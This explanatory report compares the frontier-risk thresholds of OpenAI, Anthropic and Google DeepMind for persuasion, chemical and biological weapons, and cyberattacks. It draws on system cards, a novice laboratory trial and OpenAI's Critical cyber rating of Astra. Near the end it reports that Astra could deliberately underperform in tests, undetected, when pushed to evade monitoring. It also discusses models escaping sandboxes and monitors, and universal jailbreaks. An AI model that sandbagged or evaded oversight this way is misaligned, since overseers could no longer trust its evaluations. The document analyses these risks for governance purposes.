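Deep research, OpenAI's tool for long research tasks, played both games without its web browser. It won fewer payments than o3-mini but more money, taking 21% of the total available compared with 9%. Its average payment was about $58 (0.21 × $100 ÷ 0.36), compared with about $11 for o3-mini. GPT-4.5 often asked for just $2 or $3, which won it many small payments. Which model is the best manipulator depends on whether one counts payments or dollars, and OpenAI's definition of High gives no reason to prefer either.

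These tests were also far removed from the threshold they were meant to help assess. A model might write better replies than most Reddit users, or fool GPT-4o in a game, without being able to sway a country. OpenAI also sensibly considered factors that affect risk but have little to do with how persuasive the model is. Its *deep research system card* noted that the tool was slow, expensive to run and subject to tight usage limits, so anyone planning mass persuasion would probably choose something cheaper and less wordy.

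### No released model scored High

OpenAI did not release any model with a High persuasion score after safeguards. The scorecard in its *GPT-4.5 system card* states the rule that only models that score Medium or lower after safeguards "can be deployed". The published results suggest that the models would have scored below High even without safeguards. GPT-4o was borderline Medium before any safeguards, and OpenAI found that o3-mini did not outperform top human writers. As of February 2025, OpenAI had not seen any model score above the 95th percentile in the ChangeMyView test.

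OpenAI therefore never had to lower a released model's persuasion score from High, which might have been difficult. Refusals can be very effective in biology. In OpenAI's tests on one set of questions about making biological weapons, GPT-4.5 scored up to 59% before safeguards, while the finished model refused to answer and scored 0%. But GPT-4.5 did not refuse at all in the codeword game. People ask for convincing arguments for many legitimate reasons, so a model that refused every such request would be of little use to a lawyer, a charity or a student.

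### Where the match with ASL-3 fails

The table below compares a High persuasion score with Anthropic's threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the lower of the two weapons thresholds that go with ASL-3.

| Part of the threshold | OpenAI's High persuasion level (2023) | Anthropic's threshold for known weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Persuasion, including deception and social engineering | Chemical and biological weapons |
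| Actor | Not specified | People with basic training |
| Outcome | Content as persuasive as a country-wide change agent's | Significant help with creating or obtaining a weapon and with deploying it |
| Baseline | Human persuaders | None stated |
| Harm | Dramatic effects on elections | "Catastrophic damages" |
| Evidence | Tests before and after safeguards, with a review by the Safety Advisory Group | A written judgement that the company's leaders approve |
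| Consequence | No release until the score is Medium or lower, and stronger security | ASL-3 safeguards |

A High persuasion score and ASL-3 have roughly similar consequences, since both companies add protections against misuse and theft, but they differ in everything that leads up to those consequences. The difference in domain alone means that one can't be converted into the other. Suppose a company trained a model that was an extremely persuasive political speaker but had only a school-level knowledge of biology. OpenAI would have rated it High under the 2023 framework and held back its release, while Anthropic would have had no reason to apply ASL-3. A model that wrote dull prose but expertly guided beginners through laboratory work would have called for ASL-3 but not a High persuasion score.

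Persuasive ability could still matter indirectly to Anthropic's thresholds. If an AI system with its own goals could persuade employees to give it access to sensitive equipment, that would be relevant to the threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. But persuasion would be only one piece of evidence of sabotage risk, and a model that was good only at persuading voters would not reach the threshold.

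### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it concluded that persuasion did not fit its five criteria for a Tracked Category. It referred to its definition of severe harm but did not go through the criteria one by one, so outsiders have to work out which ones persuasion failed.

The most obvious possible reason is severity. OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, and a model could swing an election without directly causing any of these. Persuasion also tends to work slowly, which gives opponents time to respond, so its harms may be neither immediate nor impossible to remedy.

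Persuasion was also hard to measure. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in its reports on deep research and GPT-4.5 that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion. A message's real-world effect also depends on how its senders personalise it, how widely they spread it, and how people encounter it over time. The influence operations OpenAI had detected often depended on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a test of a single Reddit reply can't measure.

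Persuasion is more plausibly a new harm. Under OpenAI's criteria, a harm can count as new if older tools could not have produced it at the same scale or cost, and in 2023 the company was worried about cheap, large-scale persuasion.

OpenAI now deals with persuasion through other policies, including restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations into misuse, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws that help people trace the origin of digital content. Persuasion did not become a Research Category either, but two of those categories cover parts of it. Long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering where an attack requires it, and undermining safeguards includes deception.

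There are good objections to the removal. If the severity test counts only deaths, injuries and dollars, it leaves out damage to democracy, so persuasion may fail the test however persuasive models become. The harm may also be hard to undo, because voters who later change their minds usually have to live with the result of an election for years.

The replacement policies set rules for customers and have investigators look for abuse of products already in use. Under the 2023 framework, by contrast, a High persuasion score would have blocked the release itself. Since April 2025, no level of persuasive ability has been enough to block a release under the Preparedness Framework.

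In OpenAI's defence, a threshold for models works poorly if most of the harm depends on how people distribute the messages. The High level was also so vague that the company might not have recognised a model that reached it. These are strong arguments for replacing the 2023 threshold, but weaker ones for having no threshold at all. Five months after OpenAI's decision, Google DeepMind added one to its own framework.

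### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind introduced a critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and calls it "Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)" in the April 2026 version. A model reaches this level if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified, and if it is reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale".

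This differs from OpenAI's old High level, which covered static content, such as articles, as well as conversations. OpenAI could have rated a model High for writing articles as persuasive as a national leader's, even if readers never interacted with the model. Such a model would fit Google DeepMind's definition poorly. A chatbot that gradually talked many lonely people into ruinous decisions, but lacked the broad appeal of a country-wide change agent, could meet Google DeepMind's definition without being High on OpenAI's scale.

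The baselines also differ. OpenAI compared a model with human persuaders, while Google DeepMind asks how much harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI. A model of only average persuasiveness could add a great deal of harm by Google DeepMind's standard if it talked to millions of people at once.

Google DeepMind describes research on severe risks from manipulation as "nascent" and warns that the threshold may change substantially. The framework does not specify which tests the company uses for manipulation, what score would set off an alert, or which contexts count as high-stakes. Outsiders therefore cannot predict how a particular test result would affect a Gemini model's rating.

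Google DeepMind and OpenAI seem to agree about some of the underlying facts. Google DeepMind argues that very costly security against theft is not justified for a manipulative model, because harm from manipulation develops more slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy involves much the same considerations. But Google DeepMind uses them to decide how much security the model needs, whereas under OpenAI's criteria they can exclude a risk from its framework altogether.

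OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for persuasion, but OpenAI is still subject to outside rules on it. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has its own category for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI handles its duties under EU law in the separate Frontier Governance Framework.

### A strong result without a common label

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found in their preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were in real money, which makes the result more informative than a game in which one model asks another for imaginary dollars. The result also goes beyond OpenAI's 2023 sample scorecard, where a hypothetical model rated Medium was no better than humans at raising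 money for charity.

On OpenAI's 2023 scale, a model with this ability would have been more persuasive than the typical human persuader, the standard that defined Medium. It is less clear whether it would have been rated High, since a debate champion is not necessarily a country-wide change agent, but the Safety Advisory Group would have had to consider the question before release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the same result does not count towards any High or Critical threshold. It would not require ASL-3 at Anthropic either.

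Google DeepMind does have a threshold relevant to the result, because giving money is a change in behaviour and not just in opinion. But donating to charity may not count as a high-stakes context, and it doesn't cause severe harm. If a Gemini model achieved the same result, the company would have good reason to test it in more dangerous settings before deciding whether it had reached the CCL.

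## Do the biological and chemical weapons thresholds match?

The three companies' thresholds match more closely in biology and chemistry than in any other domain, but only at the lower of two levels. At that level, all three watch for a model that would help people with little expertise or money to attack with a known kind of weapon. Google DeepMind has no higher threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one, mainly for new kinds of weapon, but the two differ a good deal.

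### A definition most of the industry shares

In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, compared their biosafety thresholds and those of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes them as "slight variations on the same core" threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with what other resources would allow. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift".

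The companies could have set risk or compute thresholds instead of capability thresholds. A risk threshold would state an unacceptable probability of an attack, but nobody can estimate that probability reliably. A compute threshold limits the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model can do in biology. The Frontier Model Forum regards capability thresholds as a compromise between the two.

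Developers can agree on a danger but label it differently. A model that makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon is "Critical" at Microsoft, while OpenAI uses "High" for nearly the same ability. The companies also define skill levels differently. Microsoft gives someone with a STEM education as an example of a "medium-skilled" actor, but a person with a biology degree could count as a "novice" under OpenAI's definition.

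The Forum acknowledged the weakest part of the consensus, which is that every company requires the uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but none defines the word it uses. The Forum also warned that information alone may not get anyone past practical obstacles such as finding a laboratory and obtaining materials. It therefore recommended that companies treat the threshold mainly as a reason to investigate further or add safeguards.

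### Known weapons and inexperienced people

The Forum's comparison is out of date for two of the three companies. The table shows the wording the Forum recorded next to the wording used since.

| Company | Threshold in May 2025 | Current threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic STEM background in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic |
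| OpenAI | Meaningful help that lets a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Unchanged |
| Google DeepMind | Significant help for a low-resourced actor with laboratory procedures, substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe almost the same person. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate STEM degree, which easily fits OpenAI's definition of a novice. Google DeepMind's definition is harder to compare because it concerns the actors' resources. In explaining how well developers should protect such a model against theft, Google DeepMind expects these actors to be worse at stealing models than groups in RAND's OC3 category, such as cybercrime syndicates. This suggests small or loosely organised groups, but doesn't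 show how much biology they know.

Anthropic and OpenAI also both seem to worry that more people will become able to attack, even if no single attack is worse than before. When Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it said its main concern at this threshold was large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought people were more likely to get this access through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many requests, than through theft. OpenAI describes the danger at High as more likely and more frequent terrorist attacks by non-state groups using known threats.

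The two thresholds have nevertheless diverged in one respect. In 2025, Anthropic's threshold used the wording "obtaining, producing, or deploying", so a model could meet it by helping with only one stage. The present wording joins the stages with "and", so help with production alone may no longer be enough, though it still meets OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic may not have intended this change, since the new wording could just be a looser description of the same attack.

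The baselines have changed too. In 2025, Anthropic compared a model with the online resources of 2023, and assumed that attackers had funding, up to a year and no initial expertise. Its current threshold for known weapons includes neither that comparison nor those assumptions. The Forum's table shows no baseline in Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold, but the company now compares its models with a world without generative AI.

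The Frontier Model Forum explains why the choice is difficult. If a company compares each model with whatever is already available, it can miss a large increase in risk that builds up in small steps. Suppose the share of novices who can complete a procedure rises by four percentage points with each new model. After five models the total increase is 20 points, but no single model has added more than four. Comparing every model with a fixed year avoids this problem, but the conditions of that year become harder to reproduce. For example, testers in late 2026 can't easily give volunteers the internet as it was in 2021.

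The thresholds match less well for chemical weapons. A model that helps a novice kill 200 people in a chemical attack seems to meet OpenAI's High threshold, whose wording requires only a "known" chemical threat, but 200 deaths are far below OpenAI's general definition of severe harm. At Google DeepMind, the same model might reach only the tracked capability level (TCL) for less than severe harm. Anthropic would have to decide whether such a weapon had serious potential for catastrophe.

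OpenAI also prioritizes biological tests, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A High rating in "biological and chemical" capabilities therefore mostly reflects biological capability, and the tests might miss a model that is unusually capable in chemistry.

### New weapons and expert teams

Anthropic has rewritten its higher threshold twice since introducing it in March 2025, when it was called CBRN-4.

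| In force from | Who gains the ability | What the model has to do | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantially increase their ability to develop CBRN weapons | Not stated |
| February 2026 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Significantly help them make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Far beyond COVID-19 |
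| May 2026 | A well-resourced team without the rarest specialists | Take the place of a world-leading specialist throughout the project | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Version 3.3 of the policy introduced the latest wording, and version 3.4 keeps it. The wording is based on Anthropic's belief that the main barrier to new chemical and biological weapons is a shortage of people with the right expertise, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. Its example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from leading international programmes. Such a team might still fail if no top specialist would join it. A model crosses the threshold when it enables the team to do without that specialist from design to deployment.

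The current threshold excludes some kinds of help that used to count. In March 2025, a model could cross the threshold by substantially speeding up a weapons programme's existing work. A model that halved the time a group of leading specialists needed could have qualified then, but it might not today, because the group already has the expertise that the model would have to replace.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that Anthropic described the latest revision as a clarification and not a change of substance. In its changelog, Anthropic says the purpose was to better track "the threat model of concern". But the revision seems to be more than a clarification. It lowered the required harm and raised the required help from significant assistance to replacing a specialist, so a model could cross the old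 threshold without crossing the new one, or the reverse.

Two weeks after the revision, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Significant help to capable teams was much of what the February threshold required, so whether Mythos 5 would have crossed it depends on the remaining condition, damage far beyond COVID-19. In Anthropic's defence, a model can give an expert team significant help just by being a good research assistant, so the February threshold risked covering nearly every strong model.

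A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in Class A, the top category used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The second is that, when connected to laboratory equipment, it completes the whole process of making a new or regulated biological threat without human intervention.

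OpenAI's first route resembles Anthropic's threshold, but a model could meet it without replacing an expert. If a world-leading specialist had been stuck for years and a model supplied the missing idea, the model could be Critical under OpenAI's framework. It would not meet Anthropic's threshold, because it would have helped the specialist rather than replaced them. The two companies also measure harm differently. OpenAI associates Class A agents with high mortality and easy transmission. COVID-19 killed millions of people but only a small share of those it infected, so a new disease like it could meet Anthropic's condition and still fall short of OpenAI's comparison to Class A agents.

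OpenAI's second route to Critical covers a model that does the work itself, a case that neither of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds treats separately. OpenAI would class an automated laboratory as Critical if it could make a known, regulated agent. Anthropic would probably put the same laboratory under its lower threshold, if people with basic training could use it to make and deploy a weapon.

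Google DeepMind's single critical capability level (CCL) covers both known and new weapons. A model that helped a small group copy an old weapon would reach the same level as one that helped the group start an unprecedented pandemic. A model useful only to well-funded, expert programmes might not reach the level, because the definition covers only actors with low to medium resources.

### Three decisions in the summer of 2025

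In just over ten weeks in 2025, each company announced that one of its models had come close enough to the lower threshold to warrant action, but none found that a model had crossed it.

Anthropic was first, releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. It had clearly ruled out that any earlier model had crossed its threshold for CBRN weapons, but it could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had been in force for eight days, that doubt was enough to require ASL-3. Anthropic did rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

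Part of the evidence came from an experiment in which small groups of people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude that lacked safeguards. Graders gave the internet group's plans an average score of 25%, and those of the group using Opus 4 an average of 63%. These scores measure the quality of the written plans, not how many participants could have carried them out.

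OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI chose to treat the system as High in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards. It had tested the system's biological knowledge and ability to solve laboratory problems, and had brought in outside specialists. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its approach precautionary. The framework did not require OpenAI to act on doubt alone, so it had more discretion than Anthropic.

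Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 models came under version 2.0 of its framework, which the company's *Our approach to safety* lists as applying from 4 February to 22 September 2025. The company judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had detailed technical knowledge but did not consistently help users through the hardest stages of making a weapon. On 1 August it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends more time reasoning. Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold for CBRN, so Google DeepMind added safeguards as a precaution while it continued to investigate.

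| Company and model | Announced result | Did the company find that the model had crossed? | Status of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards activated | No, but it could not rule this out | Precaution that the policy required |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as High | No, it lacked definitive evidence | Precaution that the company chose |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached | No, it continued to investigate | Finding about the alert, precaution about the CCL |

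Google DeepMind's alert, rather than its CCL, was thus the closest counterpart to OpenAI's "treated as High". The announcements don't show whether Google's model was a stage behind the other two, as pairing ASL-3 and High with the CCL would suggest. Each company relied on its own tests, and all three said they could neither confirm nor rule out that their models were dangerous.

### From precaution to routine

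In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic began calling its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. It treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. With Claude Opus 4, it was still unsure whether the model had reached the lower threshold.

OpenAI has kept its precautionary wording. In August 2025, it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. In February 2026, it wrote that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, as High in biology "like other recent models". OpenAI's Critical designation of Astra in September 2026 was for cybersecurity.

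Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had not reached the CBRN critical capability level (CCL). It found the model's information accurate and sometimes usable, but generally too incomplete to significantly help actors with low to medium resources. In April 2026, the company introduced a tracked level below the CCL, so later Gemini models can reach that level without reaching the CCL.

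The companies may have reached different conclusions because their models differ, because Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to meet, or because Google DeepMind wants stronger evidence before declaring that a model has met it. The published results don't show which of these explanations are right.

OpenAI's repeated use of "treated as High" also shows how a precaution can become permanent. A new model usually has at least as much biological knowledge as the one before it, so a company that could not rule out a danger in the older model can rarely rule it out in the newer one. The label therefore carries over with each release, and may stay in place for years without anyone showing that the models help novices achieve more in a laboratory.

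### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, is the most direct test of this question so far. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The novices attempted five tasks in a real laboratory that together represented a demanding piece of virology work. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which participants had used AI.

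The main measure was how many people completed the workflow. About four people (5.2%) did so in the AI group, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and there was no statistically significant difference on any individual task either.

Other results were more favourable to the models, with the AI group succeeding more often in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance). In an analysis they added after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

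So few people in either group finished that the headline result is compatible with very different levels of danger. A standard approximation puts the ratio between the two completion rates between about 0.2 and 2.8, so the models might have greatly reduced the completion rate or nearly tripled it. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6% completion rate.

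A larger trial would narrow the range, but it wouldn't settle what counts as "significant" uplift. With enough volunteers, researchers could show convincingly that a model raised the success rate by 5%, which would be statistically significant but probably unimportant. Even if a 1.4-fold increase were firmly established, each company would still have to judge whether it was significant.

The trial also matches each threshold only in part. It tested laboratory work, which is central to OpenAI's High threshold, but Anthropic's current wording also includes deployment. The control group used the internet of 2025, which is closest to Google DeepMind's baseline and includes four more years of websites and databases than OpenAI's. The trial could understate the danger because participants had less than three months, whereas under Anthropic's 2025 threshold, attackers might have a year. It could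 also overstate the danger because participants had a working laboratory, which a real novice might never obtain.

Still, the models in the trial were from about the same period as those that Anthropic and OpenAI had just put behind new safeguards. The result suggests that the two companies were right not to claim they had found a dangerous level of uplift. The precautions may still have been justified, since the trial couldn't rule out a tripling of the completion rate. The result also casts doubt on using written tests in place of practical ones, because Opus 4 raised the scores of written plans about two and a half times, but the trial found no effect as clear when people had to do the work by hand. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a trial from mid-2025 can't establish how much those of late 2026 would help.

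### Which labels are roughly equivalent

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds can be treated as roughly equivalent in biology. Both concern the same sort of person, known kinds of weapon and the risk of many more potential attackers. They are not equivalent for a model that helps with production but not deployment, and the comparison is less reliable in chemistry. It also matters whether a company has found that a model crossed the threshold or is only treating it as if it had.

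Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because of its lower weapons threshold, so ASL-3 worked then as loose shorthand for the same stage as OpenAI's High. Now that ASL-3 applies to both of Anthropic's weapons thresholds, CB-1 is the better term to compare with High.

Google DeepMind's CBRN level is similar but matches less closely, partly because it also covers nuclear and radiological weapons. Any comparison must also include the company's alerts. Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical are not close enough to treat as equivalent, and Google DeepMind has no comparable level.

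These distinctions would matter to a government that wanted to regulate models by the companies' own labels. A 2025 rule covering every model rated High, protected by ASL-3 or at Google DeepMind's CBRN level would have applied to ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 4 but not to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, though Google DeepMind released that model with much the same uncertainty about what a novice could do with it.

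## Do the cyberattack thresholds match?

The three companies' cyberattack thresholds do not match. OpenAI has two, Google DeepMind has one that it defines quite differently, and Anthropic has none. These differences had practical effects in 2026, when OpenAI gave a model its highest cyber rating and Anthropic held back a model with advanced hacking skills that its policy had no rating for.

The definitions use a few terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. A hardened system has extra protections that make it difficult to break into.

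### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI defines both levels by what a model can do, and gives two main routes to each.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI fears |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations | Many more attacks of existing kinds, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders |
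| Critical | Find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and write exploits for them without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal | A catastrophe caused by a single actor, who might hack military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself |

A model that automates familiar attacks on companies with reasonable defences can be rated High. To be rated Critical, it has to defeat strong defences on its own, either across many important systems or by inventing a new kind of attack.

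Neither definition specifies who is using the model, so the distinction between novices and experts, which matters so much in biology, doesn't apply. The definitions also have no baseline year. "Existing bottlenecks" could mean the obstacles attackers faced in April 2025, when OpenAI wrote the definition, or those they face on the day of the test. On the second reading, a new model that only equalled its predecessors might not count as High, because the earlier models would already have removed the bottlenecks.

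OpenAI also worries that cyber skills, unlike knowledge of biology, could help a model escape oversight. Companies test and run models inside sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, and monitor them with software. If a model could get round these controls and work unsupervised for long periods, OpenAI might be unable to track any of the other dangers in its framework.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *strengthening cyber resilience* described High in different words, as covering models that can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

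The two versions could lead to different ratings. Suppose a model can't run an attack by itself, but lets a skilled team break into a factory's network in a day instead of a month. That model fits the December description because it assists the team, but it fits the framework less well because both of the framework's examples involve automation. ailabwatch had already objected in April 2025 that AI might massively boost human hackers before it automated anything. The December wording partly answers this objection, but OpenAI put it in a blog post and left the framework unchanged.

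The December wording also makes High harder to distinguish from Critical, because it puts some zero-day exploits at High. One working exploit against one well-defended system would be enough for High, while Critical requires exploits for "many" such systems, and OpenAI does not specify how many.

### One level at Google DeepMind

A model reaches Google DeepMind's "Cyber uplift level 1" if it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at severe scale. The baseline is a world without generative AI, as in the company's other misuse thresholds. The definition does not mention zero-days, hardened targets or automation, so a model could reach the level purely by advising human attackers. It also does not limit who those attackers are, so a model that was useful only to a government's own hackers could count. The company's weapons threshold, by contrast, covers only actors with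 low to medium resources.

OpenAI's definitions are mostly about abilities, while Google DeepMind's is mostly about consequences. Two invented models show why neither company's threshold is simply the higher one:

- The first model can't attack anything alone, but it helps experts plan an attack that would black out a large region for weeks. It could well reach Google DeepMind's level, while its rating under OpenAI's framework would depend on how strictly OpenAI read the word "automating".
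- The second model automatically breaks into thousands of small businesses and steals a little money from each. It could be High at OpenAI because it removes a bottleneck to large-scale crime. At Google DeepMind, it would reach the level only if the company counted these attacks as high-impact and their combined harm as severe.

Google DeepMind has only one critical capability level (CCL) for cyber, so a model OpenAI rates High and one it rates Critical would get the same label if both reached it. Google DeepMind also has no tracked capability level (TCL) for cyber, though it may add TCLs in other domains. The only formal marker below the CCL is the alert threshold.

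Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the CCL, and thought a revised model might reach the CCL within months. The company reported the same result for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

The first of these alerts came well before OpenAI treated any model as High in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind decides how far below the CCL to set its alerts, so the earlier date doesn't show that Gemini was better at hacking than OpenAI's models. Both findings also predate version 3.1 of the framework and OpenAI's 2026 ratings, so they can't show how a current Gemini model compares with OpenAI's latest.

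### How OpenAI went from High to Critical

OpenAI gave its first High and Critical cyber ratings less than seven months apart.

| Date | Model | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Future models | It would plan as though each new model could reach High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | It was treating the model as High, as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | It could not rule out Critical |
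| 1 September 2026 | Astra | The model met the Critical threshold |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | It rated the model Critical |

The December warning followed a steep rise in test scores. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Players in this kind of exercise must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. OpenAI also said its models could now work on their own for longer, which makes it easier to keep trying until an attack succeeds.

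A gain of 49 percentage points in three months is strong evidence of fast progress, but the score does not show how close a model is to High. Unlike a real target, which may have no flaw that the attacker can find, an exercise is designed to have a solution. It also usually has no defender who might notice the attempt.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule this out. It had used similar reasoning for ChatGPT agent in biology. OpenAI also gave later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High ratings.

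On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. A similar doubt about High had led it to apply the High label in February, but this time it did not announce that it was treating Astra as Critical. It did tighten its controls and pause internal work on Astra that fell short of them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, still referred only to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. A comparison of the labels alone would therefore have missed the change in OpenAI's assessment until September.

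### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. It described three kinds of evidence, of which the third is the most relevant.

The first was ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can develop exploits for known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100%, so the test can't show how much further its ability extends. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data.

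OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently, between June and August 2026. All of them were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and produced far less text. Using recent vulnerabilities reduces the worry about memorised answers, but people had already found these flaws, whereas the first route to Critical is about unknown ones. During the test, however, Astra also discovered and used two zero-days that were not part of it.

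For the third kind of evidence, specialists had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown vulnerabilities in both and combined them into working attacks. The browser attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. The operating system attack gave an ordinary user's account full control. The Critical definition describes this kind of ability.

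It is less clear whether Astra meets every part of the definition. Critical requires exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the announcement gives examples from one browser and one operating system. Flaws in products like these can affect many computers, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that a few examples come close to meeting this requirement. The definition also requires the model to work "without human intervention", but the announcement does not describe how much the specialists guided Astra.

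OpenAI's summary of the threshold is slightly looser than the definition. It describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some steps. It also leaves out the requirement to cover flaws of all severity levels.

When the definition was new, ailabwatch thought OpenAI's Critical threshold sounded extremely high. OpenAI says a model met it less than 17 months later. Either progress was much faster than that reaction implied, or OpenAI applied the threshold less strictly than its wording suggests, or both.

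The published evidence does not show which of the two routes Astra took. Most of it concerns the first, finding and combining flaws in particular products, rather than planning a new kind of attack from a broad goal. Because either route is enough, one Critical model could be skilled at finding software flaws and another at planning and running campaigns.

The results for GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI built for security work, are larger in scale. According to a Reuters report published by NDTV, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of those vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI had rated the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6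 Cyber, as High.

These numbers are strong evidence that the model is very useful to experts, but weaker evidence that it can act autonomously. The words "used" and "helped" describe people working with the model, while the Critical definition depends on what the model can do alone.

A finding that a model has crossed a cyber threshold is generally more reliable than a finding that it has not. A working exploit proves that the model could produce one under the test conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not draw out the skill. Models may also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI set up these tests to provoke the behaviour, so they do not show that Astra hides its abilities in ordinary use, but they do make a low score from a model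 like Astra less reassuring.

### Why Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Anthropic considered cyberattacks in its earlier policies. Version 2.2, from May 2025, listed "Cyber Operations" separately from the thresholds, as a capability that needed significant investigation. Anthropic described it as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Its examples included discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and running extensive intrusions that are hard to detect.

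This description was broader than OpenAI's High threshold in that it covered enhancing attacks as well as automating them. But Anthropic did not commit to acting on any particular result. It promised to consult experts, test its models before or after release, and consider giving different users different levels of access. It thought such models might need ASL-3 safeguards, but also that they might not, since defenders could use the same skills.

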